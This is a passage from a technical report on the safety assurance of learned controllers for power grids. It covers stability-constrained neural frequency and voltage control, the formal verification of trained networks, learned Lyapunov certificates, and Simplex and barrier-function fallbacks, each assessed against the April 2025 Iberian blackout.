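with thresholds c_2, c_3 and so on in rising order. Each time ω passes a threshold, another unit switches on, and the slope becomes the sum of all the q values so far. With thresholds at 0.1 and 0.3 Hz and q values of 100, 200 and −250, the slopes are 100, 300 and 50 MW per hertz. At 0.4 Hz the response is 10 + 60 + 5 = 75 MW. One of the q values is negative, but no slope is.

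Training adjusts the slopes directly and keeps them from going below zero, so the curve always meets the condition. A mirror image handles frequencies below normal, and a final step cuts the output off at the battery's power limits. Cui and colleagues prove that, with enough units, this network can approximate practically any increasing curve through zero as closely as desired, so the restriction excludes very little that the stability proof would cover.

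### The test against droop control

The conventional method is usually linear droop control, in which output changes in proportion to the frequency deviation. Cui and colleagues compared it with the learned controller on the 39-bus test grid. They optimised both the learned controller and the droop slopes to minimise the same objective, which was the largest frequency deviation at each bus plus a small weight times the average squared control power.

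The learned curves had an average cost about 11% lower, which reflected reduced battery use more than a smaller frequency drop. After a sudden increase in load, the largest frequency deviation was similar under both methods, but the learned controller used much less power.

An unrestricted network also reached a low training loss, but it produced large, unstable oscillations when the team ran it afterwards. Each training run covered only two seconds and started within 0.1 Hz of normal frequency, so a low training loss was poor evidence of stability.

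The simulations modeled the generators in more detail than the proof does and also included the inverters' phase-locked loops, which is some evidence that the result carries over to a fuller model. However, the cost comparison started from frequency deviations of at most 0.15 Hz, while load shedding in most of the United States begins at 0.5 Hz below normal. How much the learned curve would help in a severe event is unknown.

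### The counterpart for voltage

Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, derived a similar condition for inverters that control voltage on local networks. They used a linear approximation of the network:

v = R p + X q + 1

Here v is the list of bus voltages relative to normal, p and q are the active and reactive power supplied at each bus, and the matrices R and X describe the lines. At each step, every inverter measures its own voltage deviation and changes its reactive power by −u(deviation). With p constant, the deviations e then follow

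e(next) = e − X u(e)

The response must again pass through zero and increase, but its slope now has an upper limit k_i at each bus. The limits must satisfy

0 ≺ diag(k) ≺ 2 X⁻¹

where A ≺ B means that the matrix B − A is positive definite, the matrix version of being greater than zero.

The upper limit on the slope can be derived for a single bus. If the response has slope s, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − X s, so the deviation shrinks only if s is below 2/X. With X = 0.5 and s = 3, the factor is −0.5, so the deviation halves and changes sign at each step. If switching elsewhere lengthens the bus's supply route and raises X to 1, the factor becomes −2 and the deviation doubles at each step. Unlike the frequency condition, this limit depends on the network, so engineers need to know X in advance. Cui and colleagues suggest estimating it from smart-meter data.

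On a 33-bus network, the average cost was 0.44 with the best linear controller and 0.38 with a neural network that had the same slope limit at every bus. Choosing the limits separately for each bus lowered the cost to 0.36, about 18% below the linear controller. An unrestricted neural network was again unstable.

Engineers can use the condition to choose the coefficient in an ordinary voltage rule, such as the one that Spain's renewable plants lacked. But the condition applies to the simplified model of a local network, not to a 400 kV grid. The model also limits each change in reactive power but not the total, which is limited in a real inverter.

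### Proofs and constraints in work from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers add a stability condition to training. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, a neural network using only local measurements learns to copy an optimiser that is given each disturbance in advance. The optimiser calculates the least support from wind turbines that keeps frequency above 59.5 Hz.

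Training alternates between matching the expert and restoring a stability condition, which requires an energy function xᵀPx to fall at every step. Here x is the state of the grid, and training also chooses the matrix P. The proof applies to a linear model with four quantities: the diesel generator's speed, power and valve position, and the wind turbine's rotor speed.

The team also tested the controller in a detailed waveform simulation of a 33-node network with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. After a disturbance of 0.75 MW, frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and to about 59.5 Hz with it. In some runs on the simpler model, frequency fell slightly below the 59.5 Hz limit. The proof covers the return to balance but not this limit, which the network learned only from the expert's examples. The expert uses as little power as it can, so the minimum frequency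 is right at the limit, and a small copying error is enough to cross it. The researchers suggest training with a stricter limit.

Neither of the proofs by Cui's group covers oscillation between a converter and the grid. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, treat it as a constraint on a battery controller. They measured how a converter responds to small disturbances at many combinations of voltage and current, used a standard stability criterion to label each combination stable or unstable, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. If the network classifies the controller's proposed action as unstable, a search replaces it with the nearest action classified as stable.

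In simulation, the largest frequency deviation was 0.734 Hz without a battery, 0.402 Hz with an unconstrained controller and 0.437 Hz with the constraint, an increase of only 0.035 Hz over the unconstrained controller. In a hardware test, the converter's currents oscillated at the operating points that the unconstrained controller had chosen. The constraint prevented this fault by replacing those points with ones at which the currents were steady.

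The paper describes the result as 100% stability, but that figure depends on a classifier with 99.64% validation accuracy, or about one error in 280 cases. Errors are probably more common among the replacement actions, because the search looks for the nearest stable point, which lies close to the learned boundary. The test setup also had one fixed connection to the grid. If a line trips and the connection weakens, the true boundary moves, as may have happened to the solar plants in the April 2026 near miss.

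#### Reinforcement learning against a Lyapunov design

In *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*, Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025) separately used reinforcement learning and a conventional method based on a Lyapunov function to damp oscillations on 9-bus and 39-bus grids. The grids got more than 60% of their power from wind and solar. Both methods produce the same kind of controller, a matrix of fixed gains that multiplies the grid's measured state.

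| | Reinforcement learning | Lyapunov design |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute, 9 buses | 6.28 hours | 2.2 seconds |
| Time to compute, 39 buses | 8.32 hours | 53.2 seconds |
| Frequency deviation after a 70% rise in load, 9 buses | 0.22 Hz | 0.24 Hz |
| Stability guarantee | None | Yes, if the model is accurate |

Without either controller, the deviation in the same event was 0.9 Hz. The two controllers also performed similarly in the other disturbances, and neither was consistently better.

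The reinforcement learning controller in this study was trained in a simulator built from equations for the grid, so it depended on the model too. This weakens the argument for reinforcement learning, which is that it needs no such equations. They are hard to keep accurate as more wind and solar plants are added. The Lyapunov guarantee also relies on a simplification, treating the nonlinear part of the grid's behaviour as a bounded disturbance. Neither design allows for communication delays. The study gives little reason to prefer learning for linear controllers like these.

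### The assumptions, one by one

A stability theorem makes the third premise of the assurance argument a mathematical result, but all the theorem's assumptions become part of the second premise, that the model is right. The table compares the assumptions behind the frequency proof with what happened in the Iberian blackout.

| Assumption | In Iberia on 28 April 2025 | Does any work discussed here relax it? |
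|---|---|---|
| Lines without losses | Not a known cause | Yes, the voltage proof includes resistance |
| Constant voltage | Failed | In part, through a separate proof for voltage |
| Controls without delay | Doubtful, since converter controls caused an oscillation | In part, through the converter constraint |
| No current limits | Not a known cause | Yes, in the battery controller |
| Fixed network | Failed when the lines to France tripped | In part, for voltage control |
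| No protection trips | Failed | No |

The line flows cancel in the derivation because a lossless line delivers all the power that enters it. With resistance, the flows no longer cancel exactly. The error is small on most transmission lines and larger on local networks.

UKERC quotes the expert panel's finding that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon in the Iberian blackout. The frequency proof has no variable for voltage magnitude, so it could not have revealed this problem in advance. Adding the voltage proof would not be enough, because it holds active power constant while the frequency proof holds voltage constant. In Spain, voltage and active power affected each other, and neither proof covers that interaction, even if each is valid for its own controller.

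**Delay.** The frequency theorem sets no upper limit on the slope of the response because it assumes the battery acts instantly. The delayed battery fleet described earlier meets the theorem's condition, yet it becomes unstable when inertia halves. Because of the fleet's half-second delay, the slope has to stay below about 500 MW per hertz with 4 GW·s of stored energy, and below about 250 MW per hertz with 2 GW·s. Engineers could easily build this limit into the network, as in the voltage design. But the guarantee would then depend on inertia and the number of batteries, and the theorem's main advantage was that its guarantee depended on neither.

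**Current limits.** The frequency proof allows for a fixed limit on power, but an inverter's real limit is on current. If voltage drops to half its normal value, the same current delivers half the power, so the response no longer depends on frequency alone. Active and reactive power also share the current limit. An inverter that uses 80% of its current capacity for active power has 60% left for reactive power, because the squares of the two fractions can add up to at most 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Liu and colleagues include the current limit in their battery controller.

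The proof assumes a **fixed network**. The frequency condition holds for any layout, but the proof covers only the period after a layout change. Each switching operation creates a new balance point and a new energy function, and the grid may start with more energy under the new function than it had under the old one. The voltage condition does depend on the layout. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) addresses the case where the controller does not know which lines are in service. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) lets controllers share measurements over whatever links exist. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) aims to do without a grid model by using a condition on how components exchange and dissipate energy.

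**Protection trips** are the most serious omission. The equations treat p_i as constant after the initial disturbance, but in Spain relays kept disconnecting plants. The energy function may fall between trips, as the theorem requires, and then jump at the next trip. A proof that covered such a cascade would have to include the relays and their settings, many of which the Spanish operator did not know.

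### Droop control has the same gaps

Defenders of these controllers can reply that the stability proof for conventional control depends on the same assumptions. A linear droop response is also an increasing function through zero, so the same theorem covers it. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (Mo and Liu, 2025), which uses no machine learning, lists lossless lines, constant voltage and negligible reactive power effects as standard assumptions in the field. If these are acceptable for droop control, it seems unfair to reject a learned response curve because of them.

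The reply is right about the proof, but the case for droop control also rests on operators' decades of experience with it on real grids, including during faults that break the proof's assumptions. Droop control also has only one slope to check against the delay. A learned curve can have a section several times steeper than its average, and if the grid settles there, that section's slope determines whether oscillations grow. A section four times as steep tolerates only a quarter of the delay.

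This difference is manageable, though, because each of these learned controllers has one input and one output. An engineer can plot the whole response, find the steepest section and limit it, which is not possible with the learned load-shedding controllers. Controllers with increasing response curves like these are among the easiest to review of the learned controllers proposed for grids.

### What learning adds to the guarantee

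Mo and Liu's own controller has stronger guarantees than the learned ones. It divides the grid into areas that exchange information with their neighbours. One component steers generation towards the cheapest way of restoring normal frequency. A second component corrects the first's commands, using a condition that restrains frequency as it approaches a limit. Mo and Liu prove that a frequency that starts within the limits stays within them, that generators never exceed their capacity, and that frequency returns to normal.

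The learned frequency controller guarantees only that the grid settles. The stronger guarantee comes from the controller's structure and involves no learning. That guarantee is limited, because no controller can hold frequency after a loss larger than the available reserve. Its proof also uses a linearised model and relies on most of the assumptions in the table.

Learning contributes the shape of the response. In the study by Cui, Jiang and Zhang, a trained response curve outperformed the best linear response while using only local measurements. In the microgrid study, a neural network could copy the expert across disturbances of different sizes, but a linear controller could not. These gains are real, but none of these studies compared a learned controller directly with one like Mo and Liu's.

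The two approaches could also be combined, with a corrector like Mo and Liu's checking a learned controller's commands instead of an optimiser's. Keeping frequency within its limits would then depend on the corrector and its model, and poor training would mainly make the response more expensive.

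## Checking a trained network mathematically

Even if a network's form does not guarantee safe behaviour, its trained coefficients may still make it safe. Verification proves mathematically that a trained network, or the closed loop it forms with the grid, meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing checks only a finite number of those inputs. A proof by design, like the one for increasing response curves, covers every network of a given form. Verification has to be repeated after retraining because it covers only one set of coefficients.

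Validation means checking whether the property was the right one to prove. A verifier might prove that a controller keeps a 400 kV bus below 435 kV, but this does not establish that 435 kV is the right limit.

A verifier checks whether a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a set S of acceptable outputs. For a controller, X and S are sets of grid states, and g(x) is the state that follows x after one step with the controller running. The verifier then checks whether every path that starts in X stays in S for a given number of steps. It can prove that the property holds, find an input for which it fails (a counterexample), or run out of time and leave the answer unknown.

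In the assurance argument, X describes the operating envelope and g models the grid. Verification assumes both are correct, so it can show only whether the third premise holds.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network with two hidden units sets a battery's output y, in megawatts, from the shortfall in frequency x, in tenths of a hertz:

y = max(2x + 1, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0)

Units of the form max(z, 0) are called rectified linear. The battery delivers 1 MW at normal frequency, more when frequency is low and less when it is high. The property to check is that y does not exceed 2.1 MW for any x from −1 to 1.

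**Exact encoding** turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit gets a variable b that equals 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities fix its output h:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × b, h ≤ z − l × (1 − b)

When b = 0, the first and third constraints force h = 0. When b = 1, the second and fourth force h = z. A solver then searches for the values of x and b that maximize y. The two units have four on/off patterns, but the second unit cannot be on while the first is off. With both off, y is 0. With only the first on, y is 2x + 1, which reaches 2 at x = 0.5. With both on, y is always 2. The maximum is therefore exactly 2 MW, and the property holds.

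The number of patterns doubles with each unit, so 150 units have about 10⁴⁵. Solvers discard most of these in large groups, but their running time can still grow very quickly.

**Bound propagation** gives up exactness for speed. The crudest version treats the units separately. The first outputs at most 3 and the second at least 0, so y is at most 3. This ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain for control engineers, keeps that dependence by enclosing each unit between two straight lines:

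α × z ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

The slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, the first unit's input runs from −1 to 3, so its output is at most 1.5x + 1.5. The second unit's output is at least α × (2x − 1). Subtracting gives

y ≤ 1.5x + 1.5 − α × (2x − 1)

With α = 0, the largest value of the right-hand side is still 3. With α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 2.25 for every x. No slope gives a tighter bound, and 2.25 is still above 2.1, so the answer so far is "unknown".

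The verifier then splits the range of x at 0 and bounds y on each half. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit is always on and outputs exactly 2x + 1. With α = 1, the second outputs at least 2x − 1, so y is at most 2. For x from −1 to 0, the second unit is always off and the first outputs at most x + 1, so y is at most 1. Since y stays within the limit on both halves, the property is proved.

Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds in a single pass, and splits the problem into pieces only if neither step gives an answer. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. But halving the range of each of 99 inputs once would produce about 6 × 10²⁹ pieces, so the choice of what to split matters a great deal.

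### Following the closed loop

Reachability analysis applies such bounds repeatedly. It starts with a box of possible grid states, calculates a box that must contain every state one step later, and continues from there. If every box stays inside S, so does every path of the modelled grid that starts in the first box.

Errors accumulate because each box also contains states that the grid cannot reach. In suitable units, an undamped oscillation between two quantities, such as a rotor's angle and its speed, follows a circle. If each step is an eighth of a cycle, the square of possible states turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After one full cycle the box is 16 times as wide, although the oscillation has not grown. Rotor swings and the oscillations seen in Iberia are roughly of this kind, so a simple box method might fail to certify a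 stable grid.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids much of this looseness by working backwards from failure. The method calculates all the starting states from which the worst possible disturbances and sensor errors would lead to failure. The paper's examples are a taxiing aircraft and a rover, which have only a few state variables. Standard solvers for this method use a grid, which would need about 10¹⁷ points for ten variables with 50 values each.

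Including sensor error in a proof is valuable for power grids if the assumed error is large enough. During the Blue Cut fire, inverters calculated a frequency at least 2.8 Hz below the true frequency. A proof that allowed for errors of up to 0.05 Hz would not have covered this case.

### Results for learned power flow

Most power system results concern optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator outputs that respect the grid's limits. A trained network can approximate the answer much faster than a conventional solver can calculate it. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues used exact encoding to find the worst breach of limits that such a network could cause. Their networks had 150 hidden units, the grids had up to 300 buses, and each load could vary from 60% to 100% of its maximum. The calculation took an average of about five minutes on a laptop.

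The worst breaches averaged 6.7 times the largest found in 100,000 random samples. On the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload found by sampling was 16 MW, while the true worst case was 511 MW. The worst cases lay at the edges of the input set, which random samples seldom reach when there are 99 loads. Shrinking the set by 8 percentage points at each end cut all the worst cases on three grids by more than 80%, so one remedy is to train a network on a wider range of inputs than it will receive in use.

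To save time, however, Venzke and colleagues fixed more than half of the hidden units as always on or always off, because those units had never switched in the sampled data. The guarantees therefore don't cover inputs that would switch one of them, and such inputs are probably most common near the edges.

Verification tools have since become faster. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reports that, on a 300-bus grid, alpha-beta-CROWN took 18 seconds to solve a problem that a mixed-integer solver had not finished in an hour. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) bounded how much a learned solution could cost above the optimum on grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a limit of six hours per problem. Both papers used the simplified power flow equations, which treat voltage as constant.

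Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, included voltage and used grids of 57 to 793 buses. They also added the calculated worst-case breach to the training objective so that training would reduce it. Because alpha-beta-CROWN checks only whether a given limit holds, they tested successive limits by bisection, for up to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. The table gives the largest breach of voltage limits as a fraction of normal voltage.

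| Buses | Standard training, worst of 5,000 tests | Standard training, proven bound | Training with bounds, worst of 5,000 tests | Training with bounds, proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The bound of 53 times normal voltage is mostly due to a loose calculation, so it is weak evidence about the network. Training with bounds made it about 150 times tighter, at 0.35, but took 42% longer. On a 400 kV grid, a bound of 0.35 still allows voltages 140 kV above the permitted maximum. The true worst case on the largest grid is between 0.05 and 0.35, and even 0.05 would be 20 kV above the maximum.

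Another difficulty is that the guarantee covers the voltages these networks predict at every bus, which do not exactly match the actual loads. On the 793-bus grid, the mismatch at individual loads averaged about 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power. If the operator applied the network's generator settings, the real voltages would differ from the ones in the proof. Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that predict only generator settings and leave the voltages to a conventional solver. The resulting voltages match the loads exactly, but the verifier cannot analyze the solver's iterative calculations, so it cannot bound line flows or voltages across the grid.

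*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) examines neural networks that decide which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. The researchers searched for the conditions in which a network's decisions would force the operator to disconnect the most load, even after the best possible redispatch. On grids of up to 118 buses, with networks of up to 9.6 million coefficients, the search always found worse cases than random sampling did. The result is a lower bound, meaning that the true worst case is at least as bad as the one found. This can be enough to reject a network, but accepting one requires an upper bound.

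*Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) uses alpha-beta-CROWN to check whether a stability classifier's verdict stays the same when generation and load vary within a given range. A successful check proves that the verdict is consistent across that range, but not that it is correct.

These results each concern a single calculation or decision, and none covers how a learned controller behaves on a large grid over the seconds after a fault.

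### Learned Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function can cover all future time without the verifier having to follow each step. For complicated grids nobody may know a suitable formula, so researchers train a second network, V, to serve as one. Training and verification alternate:

1. Training adjusts the controller and V until V is positive and falling at every sampled state.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state where either condition fails.
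3. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and training resumes.
4. If it proves that there is none, V is a valid certificate for the modelled system.

The state can leave a box even if V falls everywhere inside it, so Li and colleagues choose a level ρ and check that, from every state in the box with V below ρ, the next state is still in the box and has a lower V. Every path that starts in the box with V below ρ then stays there and settles.

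In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) apply the loop to systems whose equations must be estimated from measurements. They use a linear approximation to prove stability separately in a small ball around the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change both approach zero and rounding makes it hard for the verifier to decide their signs. They also allow for measurement errors by requiring the proof to hold for every model that fits the data.

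This still assumes that the engineer can list all the terms that might appear in the equations. The list can include unnecessary terms, but the proof is invalid if a necessary one is missing. For example, a relay omitted from a grid's equations does not affect the data until it trips.

### From small grids to large ones

In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) try to avoid the problem of scale by learning one certificate for a whole class of grids. Nine small networks each calculate an energy for one type of bus, line or pair of buses. The certificate for any grid is the sum of these energies divided by the number of state variables.

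The researchers formally verified the certificate on small grids, starting with 200 layouts of 6 to 15 buses, and checked medium grids of 50 buses or more by sampling. A final round covered 50 new small grids and 100 grids with at least 200 buses, with 100 million samples for each large grid. They call this round validation, a term this report uses in a different sense. The certificate passed after they had enlarged the training set three times. They argue that, because the same networks serve every grid, success on enough small and medium grids makes a rigorous guarantee for the medium ones "almost assured".

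The inference is not valid as it stands. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of buses, so the balance between the bus and pair terms changes with grid size. Suppose that each bus lowers the rate of change of the certificate by 1, and each pair can raise it by up to 0.1. With 15 buses and 105 pairs, the total is at most −4.5, and a verifier would confirm that the certificate always falls. With 50 buses and 1,225 pairs, the total could be as high as +72.5. This certificate would pass at every size up to 20 buses but could fail at any size from 22 upward.

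The 100 million clean samples do not rule out violations. By the rule of three, they imply only that violations fill less than about 3 parts in 100 million of the sampled region. Because that region has at least 200 dimensions, a set of violations can span 90% of the range in each of 200 dimensions and still fill only 0.9²⁰⁰ of the volume, or 7 parts in 10 billion. A test of 100 million samples would miss that set 93% of the time.

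A second experiment in the same paper gives clear reason for caution. Han and colleagues trained stability conditions for small local grids, each on a single layout. The table shows how often a grid that met the learned conditions was actually stable.

| Trained on | Tested on 4 buses | Tested on 33 buses | Tested on 123 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 buses | 100% | 63.1% | 7.0% |
| 33 buses | 97.3% | 100% | 23.6% |
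| 123 buses | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Conditions learned on the large grid worked on the small ones, but the reverse failed badly. Sharing networks between grids therefore does not by itself guarantee that the conditions will work, though this result doesn't refute the first experiment, which trained on hundreds of layouts. Even the conditions from the 123-bus grid held fully in only 40 of the 42 cases in which the researchers removed one of its buses, and operators need a grid to survive any single loss.

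A proof for small grids would extend to large ones if it worked component by component. The proof for increasing response curves does, so it holds for any number of buses. A verifier could check similar conditions on each type of component, combined with a proof that components meeting those conditions are always safe together. Without such a step, the October 2025 result is a formal proof only for the small grids, and the evidence for the other grids is a large test.

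### How much the objections weigh

Controllers do not have to be large, which partly answers the fair criticism that verification works best where it is least needed. A battery controller with one measurement and a few dozen hidden units is easy to verify on its own, and training can make larger networks easier to check. However, the closed loop also includes the grid, which is still large, and verifying the controller does not verify the grid.

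A check that uses loose bounds may fail to approve a good controller, but it cannot approve a bad one, so loose bounds limit its usefulness more than its safety. The loss of usefulness can be large. Only about 16% of the truly stable cases met the 123-bus conditions, although fewer than 7% met a conventional analytical condition.

Verification depends on the grid model just as simulation does. A partial remedy is to treat uncertain quantities as extra inputs. Instead of assuming 200 GW·s of stored energy, an engineer can seek a proof that holds for every value from 102 to 276 GW·s. The same works for a relay threshold known only within some range. But each added input enlarges X and loosens the bounds.

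The choice of X may be the weakest point. In the power flow studies by Venzke and colleagues and Giraud and colleagues, every load stays between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The earlier study excluded higher loads because they often left no solution without disconnecting customers, so its proof doesn't cover those emergencies. The lower limit excludes a sunny noon when rooftop panels supply most of a district's power. The network layout is also fixed. At five minutes per proof, checking the loss of each of the 118-bus grid's 186 lines would take about 15 hours, and checking the loss of every pair would take about two months. Engineers could shorten this by using more computers, but they would first have to decide to include pairs in X.

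### A property that would have exposed the Iberian failure

Before the April 2025 blackout, an engineer writing a property to verify for Spain's grid would probably have started from the grid code, which requires every 400 kV bus to stay below 435 kV after the loss of any one element. A verifier might well have proved this property in a model where plants stay connected up to 435 kV. In the blackout, however, the first plants tripped when the 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV. Han and colleagues cite the blackout as a reason for better stability analysis, but their certificate for large disturbances holds voltage magnitudes fixed, so it could not represent this problem either.

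A more useful property concerns the relays. For every plant i, and for the first 90 seconds after any starting condition in X,

V_i(t) < V_trip,i

where V_i is the voltage that the plant's own relay measures and V_trip,i is the voltage at which it trips. X would have to include every network voltage within the permitted range, every combination of lines and exports that the operators' procedures allow, and a drop of 500 MW in renewable output at a fixed power factor. The shunt reactors would stay as they were, since staff switched them by hand.

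This property is easy to disprove. Suppose that a transformer's setting raises the voltage on the plant's side by 6%, and that the relay trips at 10% above normal. With these invented figures, if the network were at 417.9 kV, or 4.5% above normal, the relay would measure 10.7% above normal and disconnect the plant. This counterexample can be found with one multiplication, without using a neural network. Albustami and Taha's screening method checks the same kind of condition across a whole grid.

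The general property is that no relay should disconnect a plant while the network's voltage is within its permitted range. Hindsight makes the property easier to write, but this general form doesn't require it, and the operator had reason to check it because Spanish plants had tripped on high voltage before. Where the operator did not know a threshold, it could have entered the lowest plausible value, and the counterexamples would have listed the plants whose settings it needed to obtain.

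Proving a similar property for low voltage would not have helped South Australia in 2016. The operator's model lacked the wind turbines' limit on voltage dips, so a verifier could have proved the property without accounting for that limit.

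## Fallback when the learned controller cannot be trusted

A proof about a model does not protect a grid from something the model leaves out, so an engineer also has to plan for the learned controller being wrong. Premise 5 of the assurance argument is that a fallback then acts in time. Grids can use four kinds of fallback:

- A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the equipment, and changes or blocks unsafe ones. The learned controller stays in charge.
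- A switch gives control to a simpler controller until conditions improve.
- System protection, such as load shedding, responds to measurements on the grid regardless of what the controller does.
- A human operator takes over manually.

A grid can have all four, but they add little protection if they fail for the same reason as the controller. Suppose a learned controller fails in 1% of severe disturbances. If its fallback also fails in 1% of them, independently of the controller, both fail in one disturbance in 10,000. If both rely on the same wrong model, so that the fallback fails in half of the cases where the controller does, both fail in one disturbance in 200.

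### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, designed in the 1990s for upgrading control software safely, combines an advanced controller with a simpler backup. It depends on the concept of a recoverable state, one from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on.

A state can be within the limits and still not be recoverable. Suppose a grid with 100 GW·s of stored energy loses 1.8 GW and its frequency must stay above 48.8 Hz. If a backup battery fleet takes two seconds to build up steadily to 1.8 GW, frequency falls by another 0.45 Hz in that time, so the backup has to take over at 49.25 Hz or above. With 200 GW·s of stored energy, the backup can take over as low as 49.03 Hz.

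With a learned controller in the advanced role, each control period works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A decision rule predicts what the system would do during the next period if that action went ahead.
3. If the system would stay within its limits and end in a recoverable state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over while the system is still recoverable.
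5. Once the system is safely inside the recoverable set, the learned controller resumes.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it therefore remains in one. This argument does not depend on how the learned controller behaves, so unlike a verification result, it still holds after retraining.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested the design on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar inverter, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a conventional droop controller. The researchers described its recoverable states with a function h that is positive only where they could prove the droop controller safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision rule estimates the next value of h from its current value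 and rates of change:

h + η × dh/dt + ½ η² × d²h/dt² + …

Here η is the control period. The rule subtracts the largest error that the omitted terms could cause, and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the system might leave the range for which that error bound is valid.

In ordinary runs, the neural network brought voltage to its target about 30% sooner than the droop controller and never triggered the switch. The researchers then searched for inputs that would mislead the network, using 100,000 starting states in each of three microgrid setups, and found 19 in total. The network broke the voltage limit in all 19 cases when it ran alone, and in none when the switch was active.

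Another test used a crude controller that kept raising the voltage. The backup took control an average of 2.8 control periods, or about 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. Switching this late keeps the faster controller in charge for as long as possible but leaves little room for delay. In the test setup, sending measurements to the neural network and getting its answer back took 4.3 milliseconds.

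The proof assumes the equations for the microgrid are exact. Damare and colleagues compared these equations with the more detailed simulator they used for testing and found average voltage differences of 0.04% to 0.12%. The switch happened 0.46% below the limit, so the margin was larger than the model error in this case. The proof does not guarantee this on another grid.

### Correcting one action at a time

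A safety filter can leave the learned controller in charge and alter only its unsafe actions. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive within the limits and zero at the limit. The filter requires every action to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If the condition always holds, h never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), which is always positive, so the system never crosses the limit.

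If the learned controller proposes the action u_L, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

(u − u_L)²

subject to the barrier condition and the equipment's own limits. A safe proposal passes unchanged, and an unsafe one changes as little as possible.

For a frequency limit of 49.2 Hz, h is simply f − 49.2. On a 50 Hz grid with 100 GW·s stored, each gigawatt of shortage makes frequency fall at 0.25 Hz per second. Suppose that the grid loses 1.8 GW, that only batteries respond, and that α is 0.5 per second. The batteries then have to supply at least

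1.8 − 2 × (f − 49.2) gigawatts

| Frequency (Hz) | Fastest fall allowed (Hz per second) | Smallest safe battery output (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 49.6 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 49.4 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 49.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

At 49.6 Hz, the filter does not change a proposed output of 1.2 GW, but if the learned controller proposes 0.6 GW or proposes charging the batteries, the filter raises the output to 1.0 GW.

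A filter cannot make up for a shortage of battery power. If the batteries can deliver only 1.5 GW, no action meets the condition once frequency falls below 49.35 Hz, and frequency crosses the limit about two seconds later.

#### Tests on generator controls

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) presents a filter for both frequency and voltage. It adjusts the reference signals of turbine governors and of exciters, which control a generator's voltage. These signals affect the grid only through several intermediate stages, so the filter applies the barrier condition to successive derivatives of h. When no permitted action satisfies the condition, the optimisation allows a violation ξ but penalises it, by minimising (u − u_L)² + κ × ξ².

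The filter was tested on the four-generator Kundur two-area system and on the 39-bus grid. Frequency had to stay within 0.5 Hz of normal and voltage within 5%. The baseline was each grid with only its conventional controls, which also supplied the actions that the filter corrected. The tests did not include a learned controller.

| Grid and disturbance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
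| Four generators, load rises 5% | Voltage within limits | Voltage within limits, larger margin |
| Four generators, one trips | Frequency deviates by 0.66 Hz | Frequency deviates by 0.62 Hz |
| 39 buses, one generator trips | Frequency within limits | Frequency within limits, filter inactive |
| 39 buses, load rises 15% | Voltage outside limits | Worst violation 5.6 times smaller |
| 39 buses, load rises 20% | Collapse after 2.6 seconds | No collapse in 3.8 seconds, voltage outside limits |

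Preventing a collapse is a substantial benefit, even though voltage still went outside its limits. In the Kundur generator trip, frequency also went outside its limits, and the filter reduced the deviation by only about 6% because the governors had too little authority to do more.

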